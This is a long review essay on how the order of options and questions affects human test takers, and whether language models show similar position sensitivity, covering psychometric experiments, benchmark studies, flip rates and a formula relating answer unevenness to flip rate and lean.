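Lions, Dartnell and colleagues (2023), in *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items*, ran two experiments within a high-stakes national test in Chile with 195,715 candidates. They varied the positions of both the key and the distractors. The effects were small but systematic, and consistent across both experiments. A five-option question was slightly easier when the key was at A rather than E, and when the most attractive distractor came after the key and far from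 it.

If magma is the strongest distractor in the question about the Earth's core, the question should be easiest with iron at the top of the list and magma at the bottom. A candidate who reads down the list may then settle on iron before considering magma, whereas listing magma above iron makes it more likely that the candidate settles on magma first.

According to Serrano-Blaya and García's review, two earlier experiments had similar results. Shin and colleagues (2019) found that questions were harder when the most attractive distractor came before the correct option, especially when the two were close together. The effect was smaller for stronger students. Kiat and colleagues (2018) found that students at all levels of ability chose plausible distractors more often when these came before the correct option. The position of implausible distractors did not affect a question's difficulty.

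### Why early options may have an advantage

Most people seem to read a vertical list from top to bottom. Soto, Lions and colleagues (2024), in *The arrangement of response options in multiple-choice test items*, interviewed 55 Chilean high school students after a test, and 50 said they usually read such a list in order from A to D. However, Lions and colleagues (2021) cite several earlier findings that some test takers answer before reading every option.

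Eye movements provide more direct evidence. *Looking into Listening* (Holzknecht, Eberharter and colleagues, 2017) tracked the eyes of 30 people taking Aptis, an English listening test developed by the British Council. The test-takers looked longer at options higher on the screen, whatever the level of the question. This result was unexpected, and looking longer at an option does not necessarily mean choosing it more often.

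Holzknecht, McCray and colleagues (2020) therefore examined difficulty in a follow-up study, *The effect of response order on candidate viewing behaviour and item difficulty*, which analysed 200 four-option questions from live versions of the test, each with about 6,000 test takers. They found that the position of the key affected both how much attention it received and how hard the question was. They warn that when a test randomises option order, candidates who happen to get many keys in last place might be at a significant disadvantage. The Iranian results would not support such a strong warning. A listening test may be a special case, because candidates have to read the options and follow a recording in the same short period.

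Serrano-Blaya and García describe another proposed explanation for an early advantage, that each distractor a person reads before the key adds to confusion or memory load. This would make late keys harder even for people who read every option. It would also explain why the strength of the earlier distractors matters, since an obviously wrong option is easy to dismiss and forget.

### Studies that found no effect

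Lee Cronbach, one of the first psychologists to study the question, concluded in 1950 that position preferences would have a negligible effect on tests. Several later studies support his conclusion.

Hohensinn and Baghaei describe an experiment by Gregory Cizek (1994) with 759 people taking a medical certification exam. Candidates answered 20 questions from a single list of 30 options, and Cizek randomly assigned them to one of two versions of the list. Some questions differed in difficulty between the versions, but the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.99, and difficulty was unrelated to the position of the correct option.

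With about 380 people per version, however, the difference in accuracy on one question has a standard error of up to 3.6 points, so an effect of 1 or 2 points would easily go undetected. A correlation of 0.99 doesn't exclude such an effect either, because questions can keep almost the same ranking while each becomes slightly easier or harder. A shared list of 30 options is also an unusual format, in which the middle is poorly defined.

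DeVore and colleagues ran an experiment too. They gave 475 students one of three versions of the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used physics test, at the end of a course. One version moved some keys from the ends towards the middle, which should have helped guessers, and another moved some keys from the middle to the ends, which should have hurt them. Scores rose in every case:

| Change of key position | Change in average score |
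|---|---|
| From A or E to C | +1.9 points |
| From A or E to B or D | +2.2 points |
| From B, C or D to A | +5.7 points |
| From B, C or D to E | +3.1 points |

Each comparison uses four questions and about 160 students per version, so the standard error of the difference is nearly 3 points even if a student's answers to different questions are independent. Only the 5.7-point rise reaches about two standard errors. The experiment cannot rule out an effect of 2.5 points, as in the guessing example, but it provides no evidence of a large one. DeVore and colleagues conclude that position has little effect on students who have already learned the material.

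Serrano-Blaya and García compared 1,989 questions with three, four or five options from 64 university exams in Madrid. The correct option's position was unrelated to difficulty or discrimination, and the distractors' positions were unrelated to discrimination. But the study compared different questions, whose difficulty varies for many reasons. If their difficulties had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difficulty of four-option questions with the correct answer at A would differ by about 2 points from that of questions with it at D, just by chance. A study of this kind would miss effects as small as those in Iran.

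### Why the findings on direction conflict

Most of these studies found a small effect, but their results differ on which positions are easier. Attali and Bar-Hillel found that questions were easier when the correct option was in the middle. In the Iranian test, the Chilean experiments and the listening test, questions were easier when the correct option came early, or at least harder when it came last. Several differences between the studies could explain these conflicting results.

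People probably tend both to favor middle options and to settle for early ones. Someone who knows nothing about a question has no reason to stop at an early option and may look for the correct answer in the middle, where it seems better hidden. Someone with partial knowledge reads down the list and may settle for the first option that seems right. Which tendency is stronger would then depend on how much the test takers know, how carefully they read and how little time they have. In Bar-Hillel's research, her students found opposite patterns in exams and on menus, which shows how much the setting matters.

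Lions and colleagues argue that the literature may be inconsistent because studies of the correct option's position have often ignored the positions of the distractors. If strong distractors tend to appear in certain positions, they may cause an apparent effect of the correct option's position. This could affect Attali and Bar-Hillel's evidence from real exams, which includes comparisons between questions whose writers chose the order of the distractors.

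Randomising the options of each question removes this habit of the writers, but it does not fully separate the key's position from that of the strongest distractor. With four options in random order, the probability that the strongest distractor comes before the key is zero when the key is first, one third when it is second, two thirds when it is third and one when it is last. Late keys could therefore be harder solely because a tempting wrong answer is more likely to precede them. An experimenter has to vary both positions, as Lions and colleagues did in 2023, to tell the two effects apart.

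In the Madrid study, Serrano-Blaya and García found that questions were harder when the most popular distractor was near the end of the list. This seems to contradict the experiments, but it is compatible with an advantage for keys that come before that distractor. They recorded the distractor's place in the list but not whether it came before or after the key. They also relied on the order that teachers had chosen. If teachers usually put a filler last, a question whose last option attracts many students may have no filler, which would make it harder.

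Position habits can also vary between groups of people because they are partly learned. Serrano-Blaya and García cite a 1962 experiment by Wevrick that rewarded students for choosing the second of four positions. The students came to prefer that position, and questions became harder when the correct option was elsewhere. A more recent study found that having the correct option in the same position for several questions in a row did not affect students' scores, so it is unclear how easily ordinary exams create such habits.

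### Predictions for a test taker who behaves like people

If language models respond to option order for the same reasons as people, their results should show the following pattern:

- **Small effects on accuracy.** Moving every key from one position to another should usually change accuracy by only a few percentage points. The Iranian estimates imply a maximum of 1.7 points, and the guessing example gives 2.5 points when half the test takers know the answer and 5 points when nobody does.
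- **Larger effects on hard questions.** Position should matter little where a test taker knows the answer, and most where it guesses or hesitates between two options. Weaker test takers should therefore be more sensitive to position than stronger ones on the same questions.
- **A special role for the strongest distractor.** Accuracy should be lower when this distractor stands before the key, especially directly before it. When a reordering changes a correct answer into a wrong one, the new choice should usually be a plausible distractor and rarely a filler.
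- **Little change in the average.** If both versions of a test spread their keys evenly over the positions, gains and losses should largely cancel out, even when many individual answers change.

The direction of a model's position preference is a weaker test of whether the model behaves like people. The large experiments suggest that people do slightly better when the correct option comes early, but a slight preference for the middle would also resemble human behaviour. A strong preference for the last position would be unlike human behaviour, as would a preference that persists on questions the model can answer reliably.

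## How the order of questions affects people, and when it can affect a model

Moving a question later in a test can change people's results far more than reordering the question's options. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, report two analyses by Albano. In a first-grade reading test with more than 93,000 test takers, questions were 8% harder in the middle of the test than at the start. In the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools, moving a question from early to late changed the proportion of correct answers by between −0.17 and +0.03, depending on the question.

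A fall of 0.17 is 17 percentage points, ten times the largest average loss from moving the key in the Iranian entrance test. But it is the largest change among the GRE questions, so it overstates the typical effect.

### Why later questions are usually harder for people

Fatigue and loss of effort are the most obvious reasons that question order affects people. Kyllonen and Kell describe an analysis by Debeer and colleagues of the 2009 reading test in PISA, an international assessment with no consequences for the students who take it. Among more than 460,000 students in 65 countries, performance generally declined during the test. The estimated decline was 0.09 standard deviations in Finland and 0.28 in Greece, so part of the difference between the two countries' scores may reflect persistence rather than reading ability.

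Practice works in the opposite direction. *Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Rose, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier studies suggesting that mathematics questions may become easier as students warm up at the beginning of a test, but harder if the same questions come at the end.

Time limits also make late questions harder. *Item Order and Speededness* analyses a 20-question reasoning test that 401 volunteers took with a 35-minute limit, each seeing the questions in a random order. The 127 slowest, who used more than 30 minutes, did 6.4 points worse on their last five questions than on their first fifteen. For everyone else the difference was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Only 5% of the volunteers failed to reach the end, and leaving them out did not shrink the slow group's loss, so most of the slow test takers had evidently rushed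 the last questions.

Under a time limit, the order of difficulty matters too. Suppose five questions would take someone 10, 10, 20, 30 and 60 seconds, and only 90 seconds are left. This person finishes four questions if the quick ones come first, but only two if the order is reversed. *Item Order and Speededness* simulates the effect for the seven slowest volunteers. Two of them scored 8 out of 20 with the easy questions first and 3 with the hard questions first, while another scored 3 in every order.

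Differences in time limits may help explain why experiments on question order disagree, since a class with plenty of time would show little effect. A 1985 review by Leary and Dorans found that sorting questions by difficulty usually affected scores when there was a time limit, and that hard-to-easy orders gave the lowest scores. A 1992 meta-analysis found small but significant effects of question order, and several later studies found none.

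Finally, one question can influence the answer to the next. In a knowledge test, an earlier question may contain a hint or bring a topic to mind. The effect is clear in opinion polls, where it can appear after a single question, before anyone is tired. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore. Half of the respondents rated Clinton first, and half rated Gore first.

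| | Rated honest when asked about first | Rated honest when asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The gap between the two men was 18 points when each was rated first and 3 points when each was rated second. People apparently adjusted their second rating towards the first.

### A model of question position

Psychometricians often treat the effect of position as an addition to a question's difficulty. In the notation of *Position Effects*, the difficulty of question i at place p is

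βᵢₚ = ηᵢ + ωₚ

where ηᵢ is the question's own difficulty and ωₚ is the difficulty of the place. Putting this into the Rasch model gives

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − ηᵢ − ωₚ))

One version assumes difficulty rises by the same amount with each place, so a single number describes the whole effect. A more flexible version estimates a separate ωₚ for every place. Hohensinn and Baghaei's analysis of the Iranian test has the same structure, but uses the position of the key instead of the question's place in the test.

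For example, a question that 60% of test takers answer correctly at the start and 43% at the end is about 0.69 logits harder at the end. Under the model, any other question moved between the same two places also becomes 0.69 logits harder. If 95% of test takers answer a question correctly at the start, about 90.5% would answer it correctly at the end.

Under the model, a given position therefore has the same effect on every question. Albano's GRE results suggest otherwise. The compression of scores near 0% and 100% could explain some of the spread in the effects, but a single shift cannot make some questions harder and others easier, as happened there. The largest rise was only 3 points, so chance may have contributed to it.

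It also assumes that a question's position has the same effect on every person, which the PISA results contradict. Robitzsch (2022), in *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, notes that position effects often differ between people and therefore between countries, so a comparison of countries depends partly on where the questions appeared in the test.

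The third assumption is that it makes no difference which questions came before. Rose and colleagues tested this by giving 1,632 vocational students in Germany questions in mathematics, science and reading, with the three subjects arranged in all six orders across the test booklets. The effect of a question's position depended strongly on the order of the subjects. Only about four students saw each mathematics question in each position, so the researchers could estimate average effects but not the effect on a single question.

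If the additive model were correct, test makers could keep position effects from favouring any question by putting each question in each position equally often. This is less reliable when the effect depends on the preceding questions, because a question can appear equally often in every position and still follow some questions more often than others.

### The reading anomaly of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American students aged 9, 13 and 17. In 1986 it found large declines in reading since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP officials did not believe the result. The 13-year-olds' scores looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline elsewhere. The officials delayed their report on reading trends and looked for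 an error. They considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, on a day of testing, had upset the students.

Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the drop in reading scores. Changes to the assessment remained a possible cause, but no one could tell from existing data how much they had mattered. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reported that a panel appointed by the Education Department also blamed the test's design and administration. The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and included more background questions. The panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker students most, since the gap between low and high scores had widened. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing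 that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics could have harmed weak readers.

In 1988 NAEP ran an experiment in which it gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to students in the same year, so that a difference between the versions could not come from a change in students' ability. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the results. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) summarises its conclusion that the apparent declines probably arose because the 1986 test had presented the 1984 questions in a different context. The investigators advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and returned to its earlier level by 1988. NAEP still considered the 1986 results too questionable to publish.

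Rebecca Zwick returned to the subject a year later in *Effects of Item Order and Context on Estimation of NAEP Reading Proficiency* (1991). The anomaly can't be used to estimate the effect of question order alone, because several features of the test changed together. Chall's objection also still has some force, since part of the decline was real. But the changes had seemed harmless enough for NAEP to plan a report comparing scores from before and after them, and they produced what looked like a national crisis in reading.

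### Why a fresh prompt removes the effect

Question order affects people only because they carry something from one question to the next, which a model cannot do when each question gets a fresh prompt.

| Cause in people | Fresh prompt for each question | Several questions in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | No counterpart, because the weights stay the same | No real counterpart, though a long text may interfere with later answers |
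| Practice | None, for the same reason | Earlier questions and answers can act as examples |
| Running out of time | Each question has its own limit on length | All the questions share one limit |
| Hints and context | The earlier questions are absent | The earlier questions are present |

In the additive model, using a fresh prompt for each question makes ωₚ equal for every place, so shuffling the questions leaves the expected score unchanged. If the score changes, the likely causes are random sampling of the answers, small numerical variations or a fault in the evaluator's program. The exception is a shortened run, because an evaluator who uses only the first 500 questions of a benchmark will get a different set of questions after a shuffle.

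In an ordinary benchmark run, no earlier question is present to tire, train or mislead the model, so the human research predicts that question order will have no effect. For the same reason, that research cannot explain why scores fall when an evaluator reorders the options.

Some evaluations put several questions in the same context. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, lets the evaluator start a new context for each question, ask the questions one after another in a single conversation, or put them all into one prompt. *SCBO* (2026), a method for simulating social surveys, describes one question per prompt as the usual practice, but groups related questions and sorts them from easy to hard. *UNICBench* (2026), a benchmark of counting tasks, gives the model all the questions about a document at once to speed up the evaluation, and tells it to answer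 them in order.

### Several questions in one prompt

Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, tested how putting several questions in one prompt affects 34 models. They joined up to twelve consecutive questions from existing benchmarks, seven in all, into one prompt and told the model to answer them one by one. The table compares accuracy on single questions with the average over prompts containing several. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, AIME 2024 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains four-option science questions.

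| Model | GSM8K, single → several | GPQA Diamond, single → several | AIME 2024, single → several |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2% → 96.2% | 70.2% → 64.6% | 81.7% → 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 93.7% → 93.1% | 76.3% → 73.1% | 73.3% → 49.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.5% → 89.1% | 51.0% → 31.7% | 54.2% → 16.5% |

On easy problems, these models lost almost nothing. On competition problems, the two large models lost more than 20 points, and the small one lost over two thirds of its score. On GPQA Diamond, the small model fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. These models date from 2025, so current models may lose different amounts.

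Accuracy was consistently higher on questions near the beginning of the prompt, and accuracy on later questions tended to fall further as the prompt grew longer. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this, because each question appeared once in every position. However, the questions always followed one another in the same sequence, so a given question in third position always had the same two before it. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of a late position from the effect of particular neighbouring questions, which Rose and colleagues found to be important in people.

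Pan and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty. The models they tested did better with easy questions first than with hard questions first. Leary and Dorans found an effect in the same direction in people under time limits.

Running out of tokens, which resembles a person running out of time, can't be the main cause of failure for most models. Pan and colleagues offer it as one explanation, because long reasoning about the first question can use up the tokens available for the others. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, spent a large part of its reasoning on the first question. But when they raised the limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, the scores hardly changed, and models often failed well within the limit.

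Their other two explanations are that models leave some questions out, and that long reasoning about earlier questions adds noise that disrupts later answers. DeepSeek-R1 often concentrated on the first question and omitted others, despite the instruction to answer them all. Omitted questions and reasoning errors together accounted for 42% of its loss on AIME 2024. A smaller model, Light-R1-7B, more often repeated itself endlessly or reached the length limit, and these faults accounted for 49% of its loss. People may also skip questions, but an exam-taker with time to spare would rarely overlook the second half of the test.

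The type of task also matters. Pan and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that a question's position had almost no effect on simple text classification. This fits their own results on easy problems, where there is little reasoning between one answer and the next.

### Questionnaires in one conversation

Researchers also give models personality tests and opinion surveys, which have no correct answers. *CAPE* (2025) gave four models a personality questionnaire, keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation. It compared three question orders: random, grouped by personality trait, and rotating through the traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo produced stable profiles, much as people do. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably, especially when questions were grouped by trait.

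*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) separates the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs. Google's Gemini played 1,144 members of a Korean media survey, answering 36 questions for each person in a single call. It completed the questionnaire three times in the published order and once in an order drawn at random for each person. With the random order, average agreement on groups of related statements rose by 0.05 to 0.30 on a five-point scale. Random ordering scattered these statements among yes-or-no questions, which seems to have weakened Gemini's tendency to give low ratings.

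Results of this kind are harder to interpret when a model gives nearly all the probability to one answer on every question. Kang tried to apply the design of the Clinton and Gore poll to a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using its probabilities for two answers in place of the shares of respondents. In 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A poll result can move from 50% to 57%, but with probabilities this extreme, a change in question order will usually appear either to have no effect or to reverse the answer completely. Changing which label stood for which answer also altered several of the results. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about whether the model responds to question order as people do.

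### Solved examples before the question

Even when each test question gets a fresh prompt, a model can learn more from the solved examples before it than the evaluator intends.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) demonstrated this in *ABCD* with questions that have no answer. Their NonsenseQA dataset contains 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four options that are also random words. They picked one option per question at random and labeled it correct. Nothing in the question can help a model find it, so accuracy should be about 25%.

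Nowak and colleagues gave thirteen open models five solved nonsense examples before every question. When the keys were in random positions, all the models scored about 25%. The researchers then moved every key to the same position, in both the examples and the test questions, and repeated this for each of the four positions. With the keys in a fixed position, some models scored above 95%, and none averaged less than 40%.

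A preference for one letter cannot explain these averages. A model that always answered A would score 100% when the correct answer was always A and 0% in the other three runs, for an average of 25%. To average more than that, a model has to change its answer when the pattern in the examples changes.

The models differed in how they used the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred directly to the answers in the examples in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B did not mention them, but its scores were consistently above 50%. Google's Gemma-3-27B used the pattern less reliably, with a median score of around 50%.

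Nowak and colleagues reduced the effect by replacing the letters with identical dashes and asking for the full text of the chosen option. Eight of the 13 models then averaged about 25%. Asking for the full text made more difference than removing the letters. Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B still scored well above chance, so they could evidently follow a pattern in the positions of the answers as well as in their letters.

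People can learn such patterns too, as Wevrick's 1962 experiment with rewards for the second position suggests, but the models needed only five examples. The risk is greatest when an evaluator moves all the correct answers to one position to test for position bias. If the correct answers in the examples move as well, a model can copy the pattern and appear accurate and consistent. Nowak and colleagues avoided this by leaving the examples unchanged when they tested the models on GPQA. Varying the correct letters in the examples, as Gu and colleagues' standard does, also gives a model no single letter to copy.

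## Whether models change their answers where people do

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed the explanation closest to the research on people. They conjectured that option order changes a model's answer when the model is unsure, as a student might be, between its top two or three options and their placement favours one of them.

One of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's examples asks what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale. Two of the five options, "overpriced" and "expensive", are plausible, while "park" is plainly wrong. GPT-4 and InstructGPT were both sensitive to option order on this question. Of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive, more than 60% were also sensitive for InstructGPT, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka count as evidence of uncertainty. But InstructGPT's best-to-worst gaps imply that it was sensitive on 43% to 74% of the questions, depending on the set,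 so a 60% overlap could be little more than chance. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the two models also said "yes" in over 94% of the sensitive cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they said "yes" about other questions.

Their test of where the leading options are placed is more convincing. They asked each model to rank the options, then looked at the positions of the top two. Placement mattered most when these two were at opposite ends of the list and least when they were next to each other. On CSQA, a set of five-option common-sense questions, moving only the top two to the ends, in one order or the other, reproduced 63% of the gap between GPT-4's best and worst scores. Keeping the top two next to each other and moving only the other three reproduced 23%.

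GPT-4 was most likely to choose its leading option when that option came first and its rival last. The same arrangement made questions slightly easier for candidates in the Chilean experiments. InstructGPT, by contrast, was most likely to choose its leading option when that option came last and its rival first.

### Flip rate and lean

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) examined the role of uncertainty on a much larger scale. It tested 41 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on 12 benchmarks, whose questions had two, four or ten options. It used lettered scoring and gave each question with K options in its K cyclic orders, rotations that put each option in each position exactly once. A question flips if the model chooses different option texts in different rotations, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip.

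For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was asked whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only once. In the other three, "heat" still received between 32% and 44% of the probability.

Evaluators often measure position bias by how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters. Ok and colleagues prove that this unevenness is the product of two quantities. Consider a question that does not flip. The model chooses the same option in all K rotations, and that option visits every letter once, so the K answers fall evenly on the letters. Only questions that flip can make the overall distribution uneven. If F is the flip rate and g(r) is the share of answers to flipping questions that fall on letter r, the share of all answers on that letter is

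s(r) = (1 − F)/K + F × g(r)

Subtracting the even share, 1/K, from both sides gives

s(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K)

Every letter's departure from an even share is therefore F times its departure among the flipping questions. Standard deviations scale in the same way:

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × lean of the flipped answers

where each of the two spreads is a standard deviation across the letters. Two imaginary models show why the distinction matters:

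| | Flip rate | Flipped answers on A, B, C, D | All answers on A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often unsure, slight lean | 40% | 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 27%, 25%, 25%, 23% |
| Seldom unsure, strong lean | 10% | 45%, 25%, 25%, 5% | 27%, 25%, 25%, 23% |

Both models have the same overall distribution, although one changes its answers four times as often. Ok and colleagues found a real example. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on one benchmark and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on another had nearly the same unevenness, but one had a higher flip rate and a weaker lean than the other.

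The identity is arithmetic, so it holds whatever causes the flips. It lets us ask separately whether models change their answers on the same kinds of question as people do, and whether those changes lean in a similar direction and to a similar degree.

### Which questions flip

Across all model-benchmark pairs, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with average accuracy. The lean correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at −0.33.

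Part of the −0.95 correlation between accuracy and flip rate is unavoidable. A question that flips produces at least one wrong answer among its K rotations, so the flip rate cannot exceed K times the error rate. A model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. At 75% accuracy or below, this limit no longer constrains the flip rate, but the correlation among four-option pairs in that range was still −0.88. It was −0.94 when Ok and colleagues measured accuracy on different questions from the same benchmark, and −0.89 when they measured it on other benchmarks.

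Ok and colleagues then looked at individual questions, treating a small gap between the two highest letter probabilities in the published order as a sign of uncertainty. If we pick one question that flips and one that doesn't, the one that flips has the smaller gap about 85% of the time for a typical model and benchmark. Flipping questions are also harder, so the gap might just reflect difficulty. To check, they compared only questions that a model got wrong in every rotation. In 76% of these comparisons, the question where the model switched from one distractor to another still had a smaller gap than the question where it kept the same distractor.

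The models' flips are concentrated on questions where the leading options are close, which is where a human-like test taker should change its answers. But almost any disturbance would produce the same pattern, because under lettered scoring the answer changes whenever the disturbance exceeds the gap between the leading options. Rewording the question, for example, would probably also cause most flips among close calls. The finding therefore supports the uncertainty explanation, but it doesn't show that position influences models for the same reasons it influences people. Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty inside the model causes the flips.

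Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how often they change their answers when the options are reordered. *Maya a1* (2026) compares small models that pick an option directly instead of writing text, using 270 twelve-option questions with the options in 24 random orders. Two of the models were about 74% accurate. One changed its answer on 35% of the questions, and its accuracy varied by 10 points with the position of the correct option. The other changed its answer on 26%, and its accuracy varied by 5 points.

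### Making the same questions harder

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) varied uncertainty directly in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*. They gave five models 7,609 Italian reading questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and presented the two answers in both orders. The easiest version included the passage containing the answer, and a harder version left it out. A third version replaced both answers with irrelevant ones, so the "correct" label was arbitrary. They also used pairs of written answers that people had rated, and pairs of comments from a Reddit debating forum, where only one comment in each pair had changed the original poster's mind.

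The results for Google's Gemma-3-12B are the easiest to read, because it almost always replied in the required format:

| Choice | "Correct" answer first | "Correct" answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Reading question with its passage | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Same question without the passage | 69.5% | 66.2% |
| Two irrelevant answers | 41.1% | 59.0% |
| Better of two rated answers | 73.6% | 56.3% |
| More persuasive of two comments | 30.2% | 82.3% |

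Removing the passage made order matter more. For four of the five models, the difference due to order rose from about one or two points to between 3 points for Gemma and 15 for Gemini 1.5. Since the reading questions and their answers were identical in the two versions, this comparison is stronger evidence for the role of uncertainty than a correlation across benchmarks. Three levels of difficulty can't establish that the growth is exponential, as Labruna and colleagues describe it.

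### When options that the model rejects matter

According to research on distractors, people's uncertainty is about the plausible options. In Kiat and colleagues' experiment, moving an implausible distractor did not change how hard a question was. If models behave like people, rearranging options they have ruled out should not change their answers.

*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tests this with twenty-option questions. In each question, three candidates received nearly all the probability when the model judged the options one at a time. Reordering the options mostly moved the model's answer from one candidate to another, as the uncertainty explanation predicts. The experiment then separately tested swapping only the three candidates among their own positions and shuffling only the other seventeen options.

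| Model | Everything shuffled | Only the candidates | Only the rejected options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% of answers changed | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 11.0% | 7.2% | 6.0% |

Shuffling the rejected options, which left every candidate's letter and place unchanged, changed about as many answers as shuffling the candidates. A preference for certain letters or places among the candidates can't produce this result. Both kinds of shuffle changed more answers when the model's top probability was below 0.9, so uncertainty mattered, but they also changed some answers when it was above 0.9.

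The contrast with people is tentative. Kiat and colleagues measured average difficulty, which can stay constant while individual answers change in both directions, and people read twenty options less patiently than four. Still, a person who has dismissed an option has little reason to change their choice among the others when the dismissed option moves. A language model, however, computes the next token from text that includes every option, even those to which it gives almost no probability.

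### Reasoning before the answer

A student who works out a problem has less need to guess. If models behave similarly, reasoning should reduce the effect of order to the extent that it settles the answer.

The results on Ku's law school questions fit this expectation. The six larger reasoning models, which scored between 93% and 99%, switched between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions after a shuffle. The two small ones switched on 25% to 30%, about equally in both directions. Random sampling accounts for part of the small models' instability.

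Written reasoning may increase position bias when it can't settle the question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters economic choices that have no right answer, and estimated their position bias with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1, and severalfold for Ministral 3 and Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the preferred position reversed. Reasoning also tended to make choices more deterministic. Perhaps a slight initial preference shapes the first sentences of the reasoning, and the rest then supports it.

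NeuronFeed's summary of another study reports a similar pattern for DeepSeek-R1, whose position-bias score was 0.019 overall but 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning. Harder questions tend to call for longer reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison alone whether the length or the difficulty raised the bias.

Ok and colleagues repeated their analysis with step-by-step reasoning on most of their benchmarks. On the same pairs of model and benchmark, the correlation between lean and accuracy was almost the same with reasoning (−0.42) as without (−0.40). Differences in lean accounted for 30% of the variation in unevenness with reasoning and 21% without, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. These figures compare different models, so they don't show whether reasoning makes an individual model flip less often.

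### The newest models, and scores near the maximum

Closed models raise another problem because they can give different answers to the same prompt. So Ok and colleagues asked three recent OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions in four rotations and then repeated one rotation unchanged. The last two columns below each compare two replies to the same question.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Answer changed when repeated | Answer changed when reordered |
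|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Reordering changed Sol's and Terra's answers about as often as asking again did. Only Luna showed a clear additional effect, of about 4 points. Much of Luna's 34% flip rate is probably ordinary inconsistency, which would have looked like extreme sensitivity to order without the repeated run.

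GPT-6.1 Sol may still have a preferred position, even though the effect was small. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four models from four companies on five MMLU subjects, using every possible option order. Position bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, too few answers vary for a preference to show. Tamba concludes that the absence of a signal for leading models on MMLU means that their bias can't be measured there, not that they are unbiased.

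This also follows from the identity. If a model flips on 2% of questions and every flipped answer goes to A, A's overall share rises only from 25% to 26.5%. The upper limit of 95% depends on the size of the test, because a larger test contains more questions on which the model is unsure and so could reveal the same lean at a higher accuracy. Tamba's lower limit is harder to reconcile with the uncertainty explanation, since weak models should guess most. Tamba attributes it to the load of processing the options, which outweighs differences between subjects. In Ok and colleagues' data, however, flip rates kept rising as accuracy fell.

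Questions with no correct answer avoid the ceiling. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose among five responses to international crises, with the order randomised for each run. In the escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first position in 22.1% of its 29,580 answers and each of the others in between 18.8% and 20.0%. Chance can't explain the excess across so many answers, but the first position's share is only about 2 percentage points above an even 20%. The preference could be larger in scenarios where Claude was undecided, because randomising the order spreads firm choices evenly over the positions. If only a fifth of its choices depended on order, about 30% of those would have gone to the first position.

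### The size of the effect

Placement range is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy when the evaluator puts every key in the same position and tries each position in turn. A question that doesn't flip is right in all of these runs or wrong in all of them, so

placement range = flip rate × gap between best and worst accuracy on flipping questions

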